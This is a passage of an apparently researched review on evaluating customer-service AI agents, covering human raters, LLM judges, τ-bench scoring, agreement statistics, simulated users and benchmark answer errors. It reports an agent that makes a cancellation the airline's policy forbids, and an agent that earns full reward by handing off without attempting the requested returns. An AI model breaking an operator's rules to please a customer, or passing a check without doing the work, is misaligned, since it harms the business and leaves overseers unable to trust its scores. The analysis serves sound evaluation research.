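# Human Evaluation of Conversational Agents and Its Replacement by LLM Judges

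## What is judged in an agent conversation, and who can judge it

A conversational agent is a language model that talks with a user over several turns and can call tools, which are programs that read or change data. Companies use these agents in customer service to rebook flights, process returns and troubleshoot phones. Developers have traditionally relied on human evaluation, in which people talk with an agent, or read records of its conversations, and label what they find. This takes time and money, so developers have turned to LLM judges, which are large language models (LLMs) prompted to read the record of a conversation and return a verdict or a score. Whether an LLM judge can replace a person depends a good deal on what is being judged.

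Researchers call the record a trajectory. It holds the user's messages, the agent's messages, every tool call and every result that a tool returned.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) records a test run in which a customer asked an airline's agent to cancel a booking. The agent cancelled it and the conversation ended politely, but the airline's written policy, which the agent must follow, did not allow the cancellation. The policy comes from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for customer-service agents. An agent may cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline itself cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason. The booking met none of these conditions, but the booking software does not check them, so the cancellation went through as soon as the agent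 called the cancellation tool.

The agent promptly did what the customer wanted, but it broke the rules by making a forbidden write, a change to the data that the policy did not allow. The customer was very likely content, with the booking cancelled and a refund on the way. A rater who has only one box to tick, marked "success", has to decide whether it means doing what the customer wanted, following the policy, or leaving the customer content.

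If the agent had refused, the answers would have been reversed. It would have followed the rules but not given the customer what they came for, and the customer's reaction would have depended on the customer and on the explanation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, where they surveyed people who had just talked with an agent. Their question about success had five possible answers, including one "no" for a task the agent failed and another for a task that the policy ruled out, if the agent explained this. A pass/fail score counts both a correct refusal and a completed task as a pass.

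Satisfaction can also differ from success in less contrived cases. For *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated their satisfaction with 150 customer-service conversations, and the ratings carried almost no information about whether the agent had completed the task. In one comparison, the researchers deliberately made an agent worse in several ways. The highest-rated damaged conversation, at 4.6 out of 7, was one they had cut off in the middle of the task.

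### The τ-bench family

Much of the evidence about agents of this kind comes from one family of benchmarks built at Sierra, a company that deploys customer-service agents. The first, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), has two domains, a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). In each task, a language model simulates the user, following a written script that the agent never sees. The agent has the policy and a set of tools, and it can reach the database only through those tools. The simulated user cannot see the tool calls.

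One script from the shop shows how much thought goes into a task. The customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief". Her wishes and the shop's policy leave one correct outcome, in which the agent returns the bottle, changes nothing else, and mentions both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

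Because there is only one correct outcome, a program can do the marking. Yao and colleagues define the reward as

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the stored one and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required strings. Both factors are 0 otherwise, so a single miss sinks the whole task. This is end-state scoring. It ignores the route: the agent may look up whatever it likes and phrase things as it pleases. The labour moves to the writing of the tasks, and for the shop the team ran each script more than 40 times with an agent, looking for ambiguities in the tasks that the agent rarely or never solved.

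In the cancellation example, the stored answer is a database in which the booking still stands. The agent's database differs, so the reward is 0. That is correct under the policy, but the score does not identify the error. An agent that had cancelled the wrong booking for a customer entitled to cancel would also have earned 0. The reward does not measure customer satisfaction, and it can also be too generous. Both policies require the agent to list the details of a change and obtain an explicit "yes" before making it. An agent that skips this step breaks a rule but can still leave the database in the correct state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a successful conversation.

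They also proposed measuring consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the number of ways to pick k successes divided by the number of ways to pick any k attempts. An agent with 6 successes in 8 attempts has an estimated pass^1 of 0.75 but a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 0.54.

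In the first version, only the agent could change anything, but Barres and colleagues added a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too. For example, a phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent can fix neither, so it has to talk the customer through both repairs, and the program then checks whether the simulated phone has a connection. A generator combines small faults like these into 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114, and confirms for each that the listed repairs solve the problem and that all of them are needed. Some customers are given a character, either a patient 41-year-old office administrator or a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms.

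τ²-bench also revised the airline and shop tasks and split the criterion of success into separate checks, which a task can use in any combination. They cover the database, the state of the customer's device, the information that the agent passed on, the actions it took, and conditions written in ordinary language, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem.

The simulated customer can also make mistakes. Pairs of annotators who checked trajectories turn by turn found such mistakes in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the shop conversations and 16% of the telecom ones. Most were harmless, but in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations respectively, the mistake made the task impossible to complete, so a failing score there is little evidence about the agent.

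Stored answers can be wrong too. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists known problems in 24 of the 50, including incorrect answer keys and contradictions with the policy. Sierra's 2026 edition, *𝜏³-Bench*, included many corrections from outside audits. It also added live voice calls and a banking domain, which Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) designed so that the agent must find the relevant rules in a large collection of documents. *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese version of the benchmark, still lists unsolvable tasks and tasks without a single right outcome among the weaknesses of τ-bench. End-state scoring can determine exactly whether the agent's final database matches the stored one, but it relies on the task writer's human judgement that the stored one is correct.

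### Who can judge

Outside a benchmark, there is usually no stored answer to compare the agent's result with. Yao and colleagues remark that evaluating real agents often requires end users to judge whether the agent resolved the task and domain experts to judge whether it followed the rules. This division makes sense because users and experts can see different things.

The user is the only judge who experienced the conversation firsthand. Users know what they wanted, including what they left unsaid, and whether the conversation frustrated them. But they generally do not know the policy, so the airline's customer cannot tell that the cancellation was improper and would have little reason to complain about it.

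In research, the "user" is often someone playing a role. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the user from τ-bench scripts and then rate the agent. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Lost in Simulation* with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. These participants type and react as people do, but they don't actually need the refund they ask for. The interface matters too. The one Zhou and colleagues used showed participants the agent's tool calls, which the simulated user in τ-bench never sees and few real customers would.

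A third-party reader has the trajectory and whatever else the researchers supply, but has to guess how the user experienced the conversation. These guesses are poor for social chatbots. *Online vs Offline* (2024) reports that third-party ratings did not match those of the people who had held the conversations, and that the readers hardly agreed with one another either. Users' and readers' ratings are closer for search assistants. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) examines 33 dialogues in which user and reader differed by two points or more, and attributes the gap mainly to how patient each was with the length of the answers.

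A domain expert is a third-party reader who knows the rules and how the organisation applies them. Such an expert is the most likely to ask which of the four conditions the agent based the cancellation on.

An LLM judge sees only what its prompt contains, and prompts vary widely. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gave judges the same τ²-bench conversations in several forms. One prompt held the full trajectory. Another kept the user's requests and the tool outputs but removed everything the agent had written, including its reassuring closing lines. A third added the task specification, which the agent had not seen. A result for an LLM judge given one of these prompts may therefore not hold for a judge given another.

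| Judge | Script | Policy | Tool log | Stored answer | User's own experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who took part | Only when role-playing; a real customer has real wants | Rarely | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Third-party reader | If supplied | If supplied | If supplied | Usually not | No |
| Domain expert | If supplied | Yes | Usually | Usually not | No |
| End-state program | No | Only as built into the stored answer | Final data, sometimes the calls | Yes | No |
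| LLM judge | If in the prompt | If in the prompt | If in the prompt | Rarely | No |

No row has a "yes" in every column. Two judges may disagree about a conversation because one of them was careless or because they were looking at different things.

### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

Measurement theory, which developed in psychology and education, has names for these two possibilities. Reliability is the consistency of a measure, and validity is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, single out test-retest reliability, which means that repeating a measurement gives the same result if the thing measured has not changed. An expert who passes a cancellation in March and fails an identical one in June can still be reliable if the airline tightened its rules in May. Inter-rater reliability, which is more familiar,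 compares different raters on the same material. Researchers who label text seldom check test-retest reliability. According to a count cited in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics report it.

The word "reliability" has two uses in this field that are easy to confuse. Pass^k measures the reliability of an agent, while test-retest agreement measures the reliability of whoever judges it.

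Validity is harder to assess, and no single number can establish it. Jacobs and Wallach break it into seven aspects, several of which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies to LLM judges. Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers everything relevant. A database comparison falls short on content validity as a measure of policy adherence if it can't detect that the customer never said "yes". Convergent validity is the extent to which a measure correlates with other measurements of the same thing. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the results. For example, if an airline rewarded its agents for customer satisfaction alone, improper cancellations would be treated as good service.

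A measure can be perfectly reliable but invalid. For example, a program that passed every conversation ending in "thank you" would give the airline agent the same passing verdict every time, even though a closing "thank you" doesn't show whether the agent completed its task.

Counting a judge's errors requires a reference label, a human label that the raters have often settled by discussion. A false pass is a verdict of success where the reference label is failure, and a false fail is the reverse. Whether a verdict is an error depends on which question the raters answered. An LLM judge that passes the cancellation commits a false pass if the label is about policy, but makes no error if the label is about what the customer wanted.

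A judge's false-pass rate also depends on whether it is calculated over all conversations or only those that human raters failed. Suppose the raters fail 20 of 100 conversations, and a judge passes 15 of those 20 and fails 4 of the other 80. The judge agrees with the humans on 81 conversations. Its false passes are 15% of all conversations but 75% of the failures. The 75% figure is more useful to an airline, which would want a judge to find the failures.

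### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement flatters raters in the same way when most conversations go well. Cohen's kappa is the usual correction:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Cohen defined chance agreement as the agreement expected if two raters kept their own overall pass and fail rates but assigned verdicts at random.

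Take two raters who each pass 90 of 100 conversations and who agree on 84. At random, both would pass a given conversation with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and

κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.02 / 0.18 ≈ 0.11

Kappa is this low because the two raters rarely agreed on which conversations failed, even though they agreed on 84% of conversations overall. They agreed that 82 of the 100 conversations passed and 2 failed. Each also failed 8 that the other passed, so they agreed on only 2 of the 18 conversations that at least one of them failed. If each had still failed 10 conversations but none had been the same, they would have agreed on 80 of the 100, with a kappa of about −0.11.

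The need for the correction is even clearer with a rater who passes every conversation without reading it. This rater will agree with the first rater on 90 conversations, more than the careful second rater did, but chance agreement is then also 0.90, so kappa is 0.

But the correction depends on how often the raters pass conversations. Had the two raters each passed 50 conversations and again agreed on 84, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.68. Statisticians call this a paradox of kappa, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* works through examples in which lopsided totals push kappa down, in one case below zero, while observed agreement stays high. The problem arises partly because "chance" has more than one definition. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* also gives a version in which each rater tosses a fair coin, so chance agreement is always 0.50 for two categories.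 By that definition, the original pair, who passed 90 each, would also score 0.68. The same 100 conversations can thus yield 0.11 or 0.68, and more studies will produce lopsided counts as agents improve and failures become rarer. A reported kappa is hard to interpret without the numbers of passes and fails.

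## User intent: did the agent do what the person wanted?

Only the user knows what they want, and sometimes only roughly. Someone who writes to a shop about a disappointing air purifier may want a refund, might accept a better model instead, and has probably not thought about which card the refund should go to. To find out whether the agent did what this person wanted, an evaluator has to ask them, and what they wanted may have changed during the conversation.

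τ-bench and its successors get round this by substituting a script for the customer's wishes, a language model for the customer, and a stored database for the customer's verdict.

The script has to settle every preference in advance so that only one outcome is right. In one shop task that Seshadri and colleagues reused, a customer has just placed an order for more than $1,160 and realises that the card has only $1,131 left. The customer would like to split the payment over two cards. If that isn't possible, they want to cancel the most expensive item. If they can't do that either, they want the cheapest version of everything, provided this brings the total down to $1,131, and otherwise they want to cancel the order. Few people contact a shop with a ranking like this. Most work out what they prefer after hearing the options, and a good agent helps them do so. A scripted task can't test this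 help, because the customer has nothing left to decide.

The simulated user lacks many of the habits that make people hard to serve, such as leaving out order numbers, misreading questions and losing patience. Comparing the result with a stored answer counts any outcome the task writer did not foresee as a failure, even one the customer would have been happy with. The two studies that had people play the customer measured some of these problems.

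### People in place of the simulated user

Zhou and colleagues used all 165 tasks from the original τ-bench and kept the agent (GPT-5.2), the tools and the scoring fixed. Three people played the customer in each task, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. Of these, 18 were proprietary, nine had open weights, and four were models that their developers had fine-tuned to imitate users or sound human.

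The agent earned a reward of 1 in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, earning that reward in up to 77.8% of conversations. It did worse with the four fine-tuned models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following complicated scripts.

Human and simulated customers talk differently in the transcripts. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in full sentences and added that it did not remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message. GPT-4o needed 3 turns, while the participant needed 8.

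Across all the conversations, people wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, while GPT-4o, acting as a simulated user, did so in 1.0%. GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%. UserLM-8B, one of the fine-tuned simulators, averaged 4.8 identifiers per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, people in 7.3% and UserLM-8B in 3.0%.

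Simulated customers are gentler than people when the agent makes a mistake. In one airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking, and the human customer replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised for not knowing which booking was right and told the agent to add three bags to the one it had found. GPT-4o proposed a change of approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These figures come from matching phrases in all of a customer's messages, not just those that followed a mistake, so they describe a general habit more than a reaction to errors.

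Zhou and colleagues combine the comparisons into an index that runs from 0 to 100. For each habit they take the simulator's value M and the human value H and compute

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

For politeness, GPT-4o scores 2 × 15.3 / 64.3 × 100, or about 48. For short messages it scores only 7. The researchers average these scores within four groups (style, information, clarification and reaction to errors). They then average the four results with two more scores, one for how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people, and one for how closely the simulator's survey ratings match people's. Groups of participants score 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0. Newer models are not reliably better at simulating customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 74.7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 61.7. But the index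 also counts things that can hardly affect an agent, such as how often the customer uses a dash, so a low score alone does not make a simulator unfit for testing.

Asking the model to act more like a person did not help. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but it also hedged about twice as often as people do, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

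The researchers used GPT-5 as an LLM judge to filter the human sample. It scored every conversation for whether the participant had played the role properly and answered the survey with care, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed. To check the judge, one researcher labelled 51 conversations. GPT-5 rejected 15 of these, including 6 that the researcher would have kept. If GPT-5 tended to reject terse or erratic participants, the people in the final data are less terse or erratic than people in general, and the true gap in behaviour is wider than reported.

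Zhou and colleagues call the simulators an "easy mode" for agents. The agent scores higher with most of them, but the study does not isolate which behaviour is responsible. It could be the simulators' politeness, their readiness to supply details, or that a language model follows its script more closely than a person does.

### Where the failures come from

Seshadri and colleagues have evidence on that last possibility. They used fewer tasks than Zhou and colleagues, and only shop tasks, but had a more varied group of participants. They first ran the shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, which gave each task a success rate of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. They picked three tasks at each level, 18 in all, and removed names and personality descriptions from the scripts. Each participant did four tasks with the GPT-4o agent, two harder and two easier.

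The agent succeeded in 45.2% of its conversations with participants in the United States. With the simulated customer, the average for the same 18 tasks is 50.0%, simply because of how the researchers chose them. On averages alone, the simulator looks like a decent substitute. Seshadri and colleagues therefore compare the success rates level by level, with a measure they adapted from expected calibration error, a standard check on whether a classifier's stated confidence matches its accuracy:

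ECE = Σ wᵢ × |sᵢ(human) − sᵢ(simulated)|

Here sᵢ is the agent's success rate on the tasks at level i, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the people on tasks it never solved with the simulated customer, and with 39.0% on tasks it solved 60% of the time with the simulated customer. These gaps of 30.8 and 21.0 points are in opposite directions, so they largely cancel in an average but add up in the ECE. The ECE for US participants over all six levels is 15.1 points.

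Some of this is chance, because each task was run only five times. An agent that solves a task one time in five will still fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The tasks at the 0% level therefore include some that the agent can sometimes solve, and a second batch of simulated conversations would not have matched the first perfectly either. When Seshadri and colleagues reran the tasks with an instruction to be less polite, 11 of the 18 moved to another level, but some of those moves will have been due to chance rather than the instruction. A fairer benchmark for the 15.1 would be the ECE between two batches of runs with the same simulator.

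An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. Over all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Seshadri and colleagues also found large differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of White participants who mostly speak Standard American English and with 39.4% of Black participants who mostly speak African American Vernacular English. The ECE was 11.7 for the first group and 20.3 for the second, so the simulated customer predicted the agent's success less reliably for the second. The difference in success rates remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, with the odds of success about 1.8 times as high for the speakers of Standard American English. Among participants aged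 55 and over, the gap was wider, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

Chance variation at the difficulty levels can't explain the dialect gap, because both groups did the same tasks and the researchers compared both with the same simulated runs. But the researchers recruited by race and dialect together, so the study can't show that dialect alone caused the gap. The agent more often performed the right kind of action with the wrong details for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0% of conversations, against 25.2% for the other group). It may have misunderstood them, or the two groups may have told it different things.

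The researchers then read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulated customer, matched for difficulty, and decided who was at fault. With the simulator, the agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures and the customer 40.0%. With people, the agent alone caused 24.5% and the customer 62.2%.

A customer fails here by departing from the script, for example by forgetting to ask for the gift card or settling for the wrong bottle, so that the database no longer matches the stored one. Outside the experiment there would be no script, and a shopper who settles for another bottle may have got what they wanted. So the 45.2% partly measures how well people play a part. The same may be true of the 63.6% that Zhou and colleagues found, though their filter for good role-playing should have reduced the effect.

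### Checking a simulated user against its script

Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, had people read τ-bench conversations in which GPT-4o played both the customer and the agent. The readers found that the simulated customer, like people given scripts, sometimes departed from its instructions, typically late in the conversation, when the model had a lot of other text to go on.

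Jain and Sandhu (2026) turned this kind of check into a score in *UserProxyBench*. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and ran 375 telecom, airline, shop and banking tasks with each of seven simulated customers. For every task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a few criteria that the customer should meet, each tied to a passage in the script or in the general instructions for simulators. A second model reviewed the criteria, and Opus then graded each conversation against them. A conversation counts as faithful only if the customer meets every criterion that applies, and a simulator's score is the share of its conversations that are faithful. Scores ranged from 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.86 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

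The agent's average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the simulated customer. In the airline tasks, the same agent succeeded 64% of the time with one simulated customer and 92% with another. The simulated customer broke the script in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent earned a full reward.

By far the most common breach was giving information too early. The simulators have instructions to wait until the agent asks, but one opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." This had little effect on the reward. With the simulator and domain held constant, the agent's success rate was on average 4.3 points lower when the customer volunteered information, though in some cases it was higher. The agent did have less work to do, making about one fewer tool call in successful conversations with these customers. Customers who abandoned or changed their goal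 were much rarer, but they cut the success rate by 51.5 points.

If volunteering details barely changes the reward, it is probably not the main reason for the "easy mode" that Zhou and colleagues describe, in which agents score higher with simulators than with people. The simulators' politeness, patience or adherence to the script could explain the gap instead. Adherence to the script seems the most likely of these, given the share of failures that Seshadri and colleagues trace to human customers. The comparison is loose, since Jain and Sandhu used a different agent and did not match the conversations with early disclosure to those without it.

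Their score also depends on an LLM judge, and they report a test of it. In the telecom tasks, the software logs every action the customer takes on the simulated phone. A program found 54 conversations in which the customer had skipped a required action, and Opus had passed the customer on every criterion in 23 of them. In another conversation, not among those 23, a simulator said it was turning airplane mode off but never did, and the agent still got full marks. The 24.4% could therefore be too low, but it could also be too high because only one person checked the judge's work, on a small sample.

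As Jain and Sandhu point out, faithfulness and realism are different goals, and they can conflict. A simulator that never departed from its script would test the agent cleanly, since any failure would be the agent's. But participants in the human studies departed from their scripts all the time, so results from such a simulator would poorly predict how the agent would do with them.

### Errors in the stored answer

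The score depends on the stored answer, however well the customer plays the part. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the shop and airline tasks done at Amazon, found stored answers that broke the benchmark's own policies. In one shop task, the stored answer exchanges an item for an identical one, though the policy allows exchanges only for a different version of the product. In an airline task, a customer whose flight was late does not want to change or cancel the booking. The policy allows a compensation certificate only after a change or cancellation, but the stored answer issues one for $150, so an agent that follows the policy scores 0 instead of 1.

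Other tasks leave out information the agent needs. In some shop scripts, the customer is supposed to pay "with the credit card" when several are on file, so an agent can follow the request and still charge the wrong card.

Such faults are common enough to affect results. Princeton HAL now bases its main airline results on the 26 tasks without known problems. Faults in the other 24 include wrong passenger details and requests for dates that have already passed. Barres and colleagues made more than 75 corrections for 𝜏³-Bench, many of them from Amazon's audit. *J-tau* repairs 6 of 50 airline tasks and 12 of 114 shop tasks, but none of the 114 telecom tasks, probably because people wrote the airline and shop tasks by hand, whereas the telecom generator checks its own solutions.

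Replaying a stored answer by program confirms that an agent could carry it out, but a person still has to decide whether it is what the customer asked for. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which adds emotional customers and covers ten domains, the researchers replayed the stored answers and then reviewed all 580 tasks by hand, finding 101 that needed correction.

Benchmarks without a simulated customer have the same problem. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), which covers office tasks such as email and scheduling, lists corrections to its own answers. In several tasks about the "last N days", the stored answer started a day too early. In another, the agent had to find the person with the fewest overdue tasks, but the program that computed the answer left out people with no overdue tasks.

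*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a benchmark's verdict is wrong. Three experts read 496 complete trajectories from four benchmarks, decided whether the agent had done what the user asked, and settled their differences by discussion. They disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | How it scores | Trajectories | Verdicts the experts rejected | Share |
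|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Database comparison and checks on the agent's statements | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| BFCL v4 | Comparison of tool calls and resulting data | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

Of the 11 errors in τ²-Bench, eight were false fails and three were false passes. In one false fail, a customer wants to cancel two flight bookings and asks what the other upcoming flights cost in total. Two bookings remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. It also makes all five expected tool calls and leaves the database in the right state. The task fails because the agent's messages do not contain the stored answer, "1628", which mistakenly includes the flights the customer is cancelling.

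In one of the false passes, a customer wants to return two orders, and the agent transfers the conversation to a human without attempting either return. The agent still earns a full reward because the scoring did not require the returns and the expected database state is unchanged. Whenever the expected result is "no change", an agent can pass by doing nothing, whatever its reason.

Replacing the program with an LLM judge did not solve the problem. LiveMCPBench, which tests agents on a large collection of tools, had the highest error rate of the four. Its judge writes new marking criteria for each task every time it runs, and 23 runs of the same agent on the same 95 tasks produced scores between 57.9% and 76.8%. The agent also behaved differently from run to run, so the judge accounts for only part of that spread.

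The audit has several limitations. It used one agent per benchmark, and a different agent would run into different faults. Vaghasiya and colleagues do not report how often the three experts disagreed before discussion. They list the $708 case under the shop tasks although it concerns flights, so that row of results may be mislabeled. They also propose their own benchmark as a remedy. Its verdicts had 95.5% agreement with experts', but that figure comes from different tasks and mostly different agents.

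### When the customer and the reward disagree

The audit helps explain the most striking result of Zhou and colleagues, which is that participants often disagreed with the rewards about whether a conversation had succeeded. Participants said that 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 were successful, and that 33% of those with a reward of 1 were unsuccessful or only partly successful.

About 315 of the 495 conversations (63.6%) earned a full reward. Participants called about 104 of these unsuccessful, and they called about 127 of the 180 conversations with no reward successful. So they judged at most 67% of the fully rewarded conversations successful, compared with about 71% of those that scored 0. Knowing the reward would not have improved anyone's chance of guessing whether a participant thought the task was done.

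Zhou and colleagues also report a Cramér's V of 0.168 between the answers and the reward, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. Refusals at least partly explain why the association is weak. When participants answered that a policy had prevented the agent from meeting their request and that the agent had explained it clearly, the reward was 1 in 81% of cases. Some of the 33% may be refusals of this kind. If so, the customer's answer and the reward are consistent about what happened and differ only in whether it counts as a success.

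The 127 conversations are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues are right that they show strict matching fails to capture how people perceive success. But they don't show that the agent did what the customer wanted in all 127, or that the program was wrong to fail it. A participant might call a conversation with a reward of 0 successful for several reasons.

The stored answer may be wrong, as in the $708 case. Zhou and colleagues used the original τ-bench tasks and acknowledge that these have faults, but the faults are unlikely to explain everything. The 24 airline tasks on Princeton HAL's list account for 72 of the 495 conversations. Even if all 72 scored 0 and the participants called every one a success, about 55 conversations would remain unexplained. To explain those in the same way, at least 19 of the shop tasks would have to be faulty, with all three participants satisfied each time.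 *J-tau* found 12 faulty shop tasks in a later edition.

The agent may have broken a rule in the customer's favour, as in the improper flight cancellation. The survey asked participants to list any rule violations, but people who don't know the rules are unlikely to spot many.

The participant may have departed from the script. If they accept a different lamp from the one in the instructions and are happy with it, the resulting database will not match the expected one. Seshadri and colleagues traced most failures with people to the customer, so such cases could well be common. Whether they count as successes depends on whether the agent is judged against the script or against what the participant wanted.

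The agent may instead have made a mistake that nobody noticed. If it refunds the wrong card but says the refund is on its way, a real customer will find out only when the money doesn't arrive, and a study participant will never find out. The interface did show the agent's tool calls, but participants had little reason to check them.

The participants' answers and the rewards conflict in as many as 231 of the 495 conversations, or 47%. The experts in the audit disagreed with τ²-Bench in 9.8% of cases. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the audit used revised tasks, a different agent and a language model as the customer. But the experts had the complete trajectory and time to read it, and the large gap suggests that scoring errors account for a minority of the disagreements that Zhou and colleagues found.

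The faults in the tasks affect the comparison between people and simulators less. Both did the same tasks with the same stored answers, so a wrong stored answer lowers both success rates. It may lower the human rate a little more, because people are more likely to reach a sensible outcome that the task writer didn't think of.

Zhou and colleagues also had language models fill in the survey for the same conversations, and examined GPT-5.1 closely. It rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 1.11 points on a three-option question, and as more worth using again, by 0.83 points on a five-option question. Its overall score for the agent was also higher, by 18% of the scale. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did, by 0.15 points. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as underestimating the agent. GPT-5.1 may equally have detected some of the errors that participants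 missed, and the survey data can't show which explanation is correct.

An expert with the script, the policy and the tool log could sort the 127 conversations into faulty answers, broken rules, departures from the script and unnoticed mistakes. This would take roughly 23 hours at the pace of the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, which took about 11 minutes of expert time per trajectory.

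## Policy adherence: did the agent keep to the rules?

A rater who checks an agent against a policy has to work through several steps and can make a mistake at any of them. In the improper flight cancellation, the rater first finds the clause that applies, which lists four conditions for cancelling. The rater then checks when the customer booked, in what class and with what insurance, and decides whether any of the conditions was met before the agent cancelled. If the agent made a mistake and later corrected it, the rater also has to decide whether the mistake still counts.

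A rater who finds the relevant clause may still be unable to judge the agent, because some clauses have more than one reasonable reading. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that seven of the 50 airline tasks depend on such ambiguities. The maintainers of 𝜏³-Bench revised all seven by editing the customers' instructions or the stored answers, but didn't change the policy. Two of the tasks depend on the same clause, yet the stored answer allows a workaround in one but not in the other. A rater who knows only the policy can't tell which reading the airline intends.

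The facts should come from the tool log, since "I booked it this morning" is only the customer's claim until the agent looks up the booking. A successful call to the airline's cancellation tool is not evidence that the agent followed the rules, because the tool does not check the four conditions. Other tools do enforce some rules. In an example from *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a shop's cancellation tool returns an error and changes nothing unless the order is still pending.

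Some rules depend on facts about the organisation that the agent cannot see, and a judge who reads only the log of what the agent saw lacks those facts too. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) covers such rules. In 300 runs of risky tasks, human reviewers found 286 violations. Giving the agent the general rules, but still not the facts, reduced this to 122.

The order of an agent's calls matters too. An agent that cancels a booking before looking it up makes the same calls, and leaves the database in the same state, as one that looks it up first.

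### Four evaluators, 2,160 conversations

Im, whose study supplied the cancellation example, compared four ways of evaluating the same 2,160 conversations. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini each played the agent in all 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench and 40 of its shop tasks. Each model did every task 12 times, three times in each of four software set-ups.

The first evaluator was the benchmark's end-state scoring. The second was an LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which read the customer's script and the conversation, including the tool calls, and returned a pass or fail. Im called it twice per conversation and counted a tie as a pass. The third was the same judge with the policy added to its prompt.

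The fourth, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, is a simple program that uses the stored answer only to see whether the task calls for any write. It fails a conversation if the agent wrote when it should not have, or did not write when it should have. It does not check what the agent wrote.

The judge without the policy gave the same verdict on both calls in 98.2% of conversations, but it agreed with end-state scoring in only 56.2%. Almost all the disagreement was over conversations that end-state scoring failed. The judge passed 929 of those 1,007 conversations (92.3%), and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that end-state scoring passed. So although the judge's verdicts are highly repeatable, at least one of the two methods is a poor measure of success.

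To find out which, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the conversations, answering three yes-or-no questions about each:

- Task: did the agent handle a legitimate request correctly, or properly refuse an illegitimate one?
- Policy: did the agent avoid breaking the rules?
- Commitment: did the agent make a write when one was needed, and hold back when it was not?

The answers for a single conversation can differ. An agent that confirms the right request but applies it to the wrong item gets a "no" for task and commitment but a "yes" for policy. The annotators saw the policy, the conversation and the writes, but not the stored answers or any evaluator's verdict. They disagreed on at least one answer in 62 of the 120 conversations and settled these disagreements by discussion.

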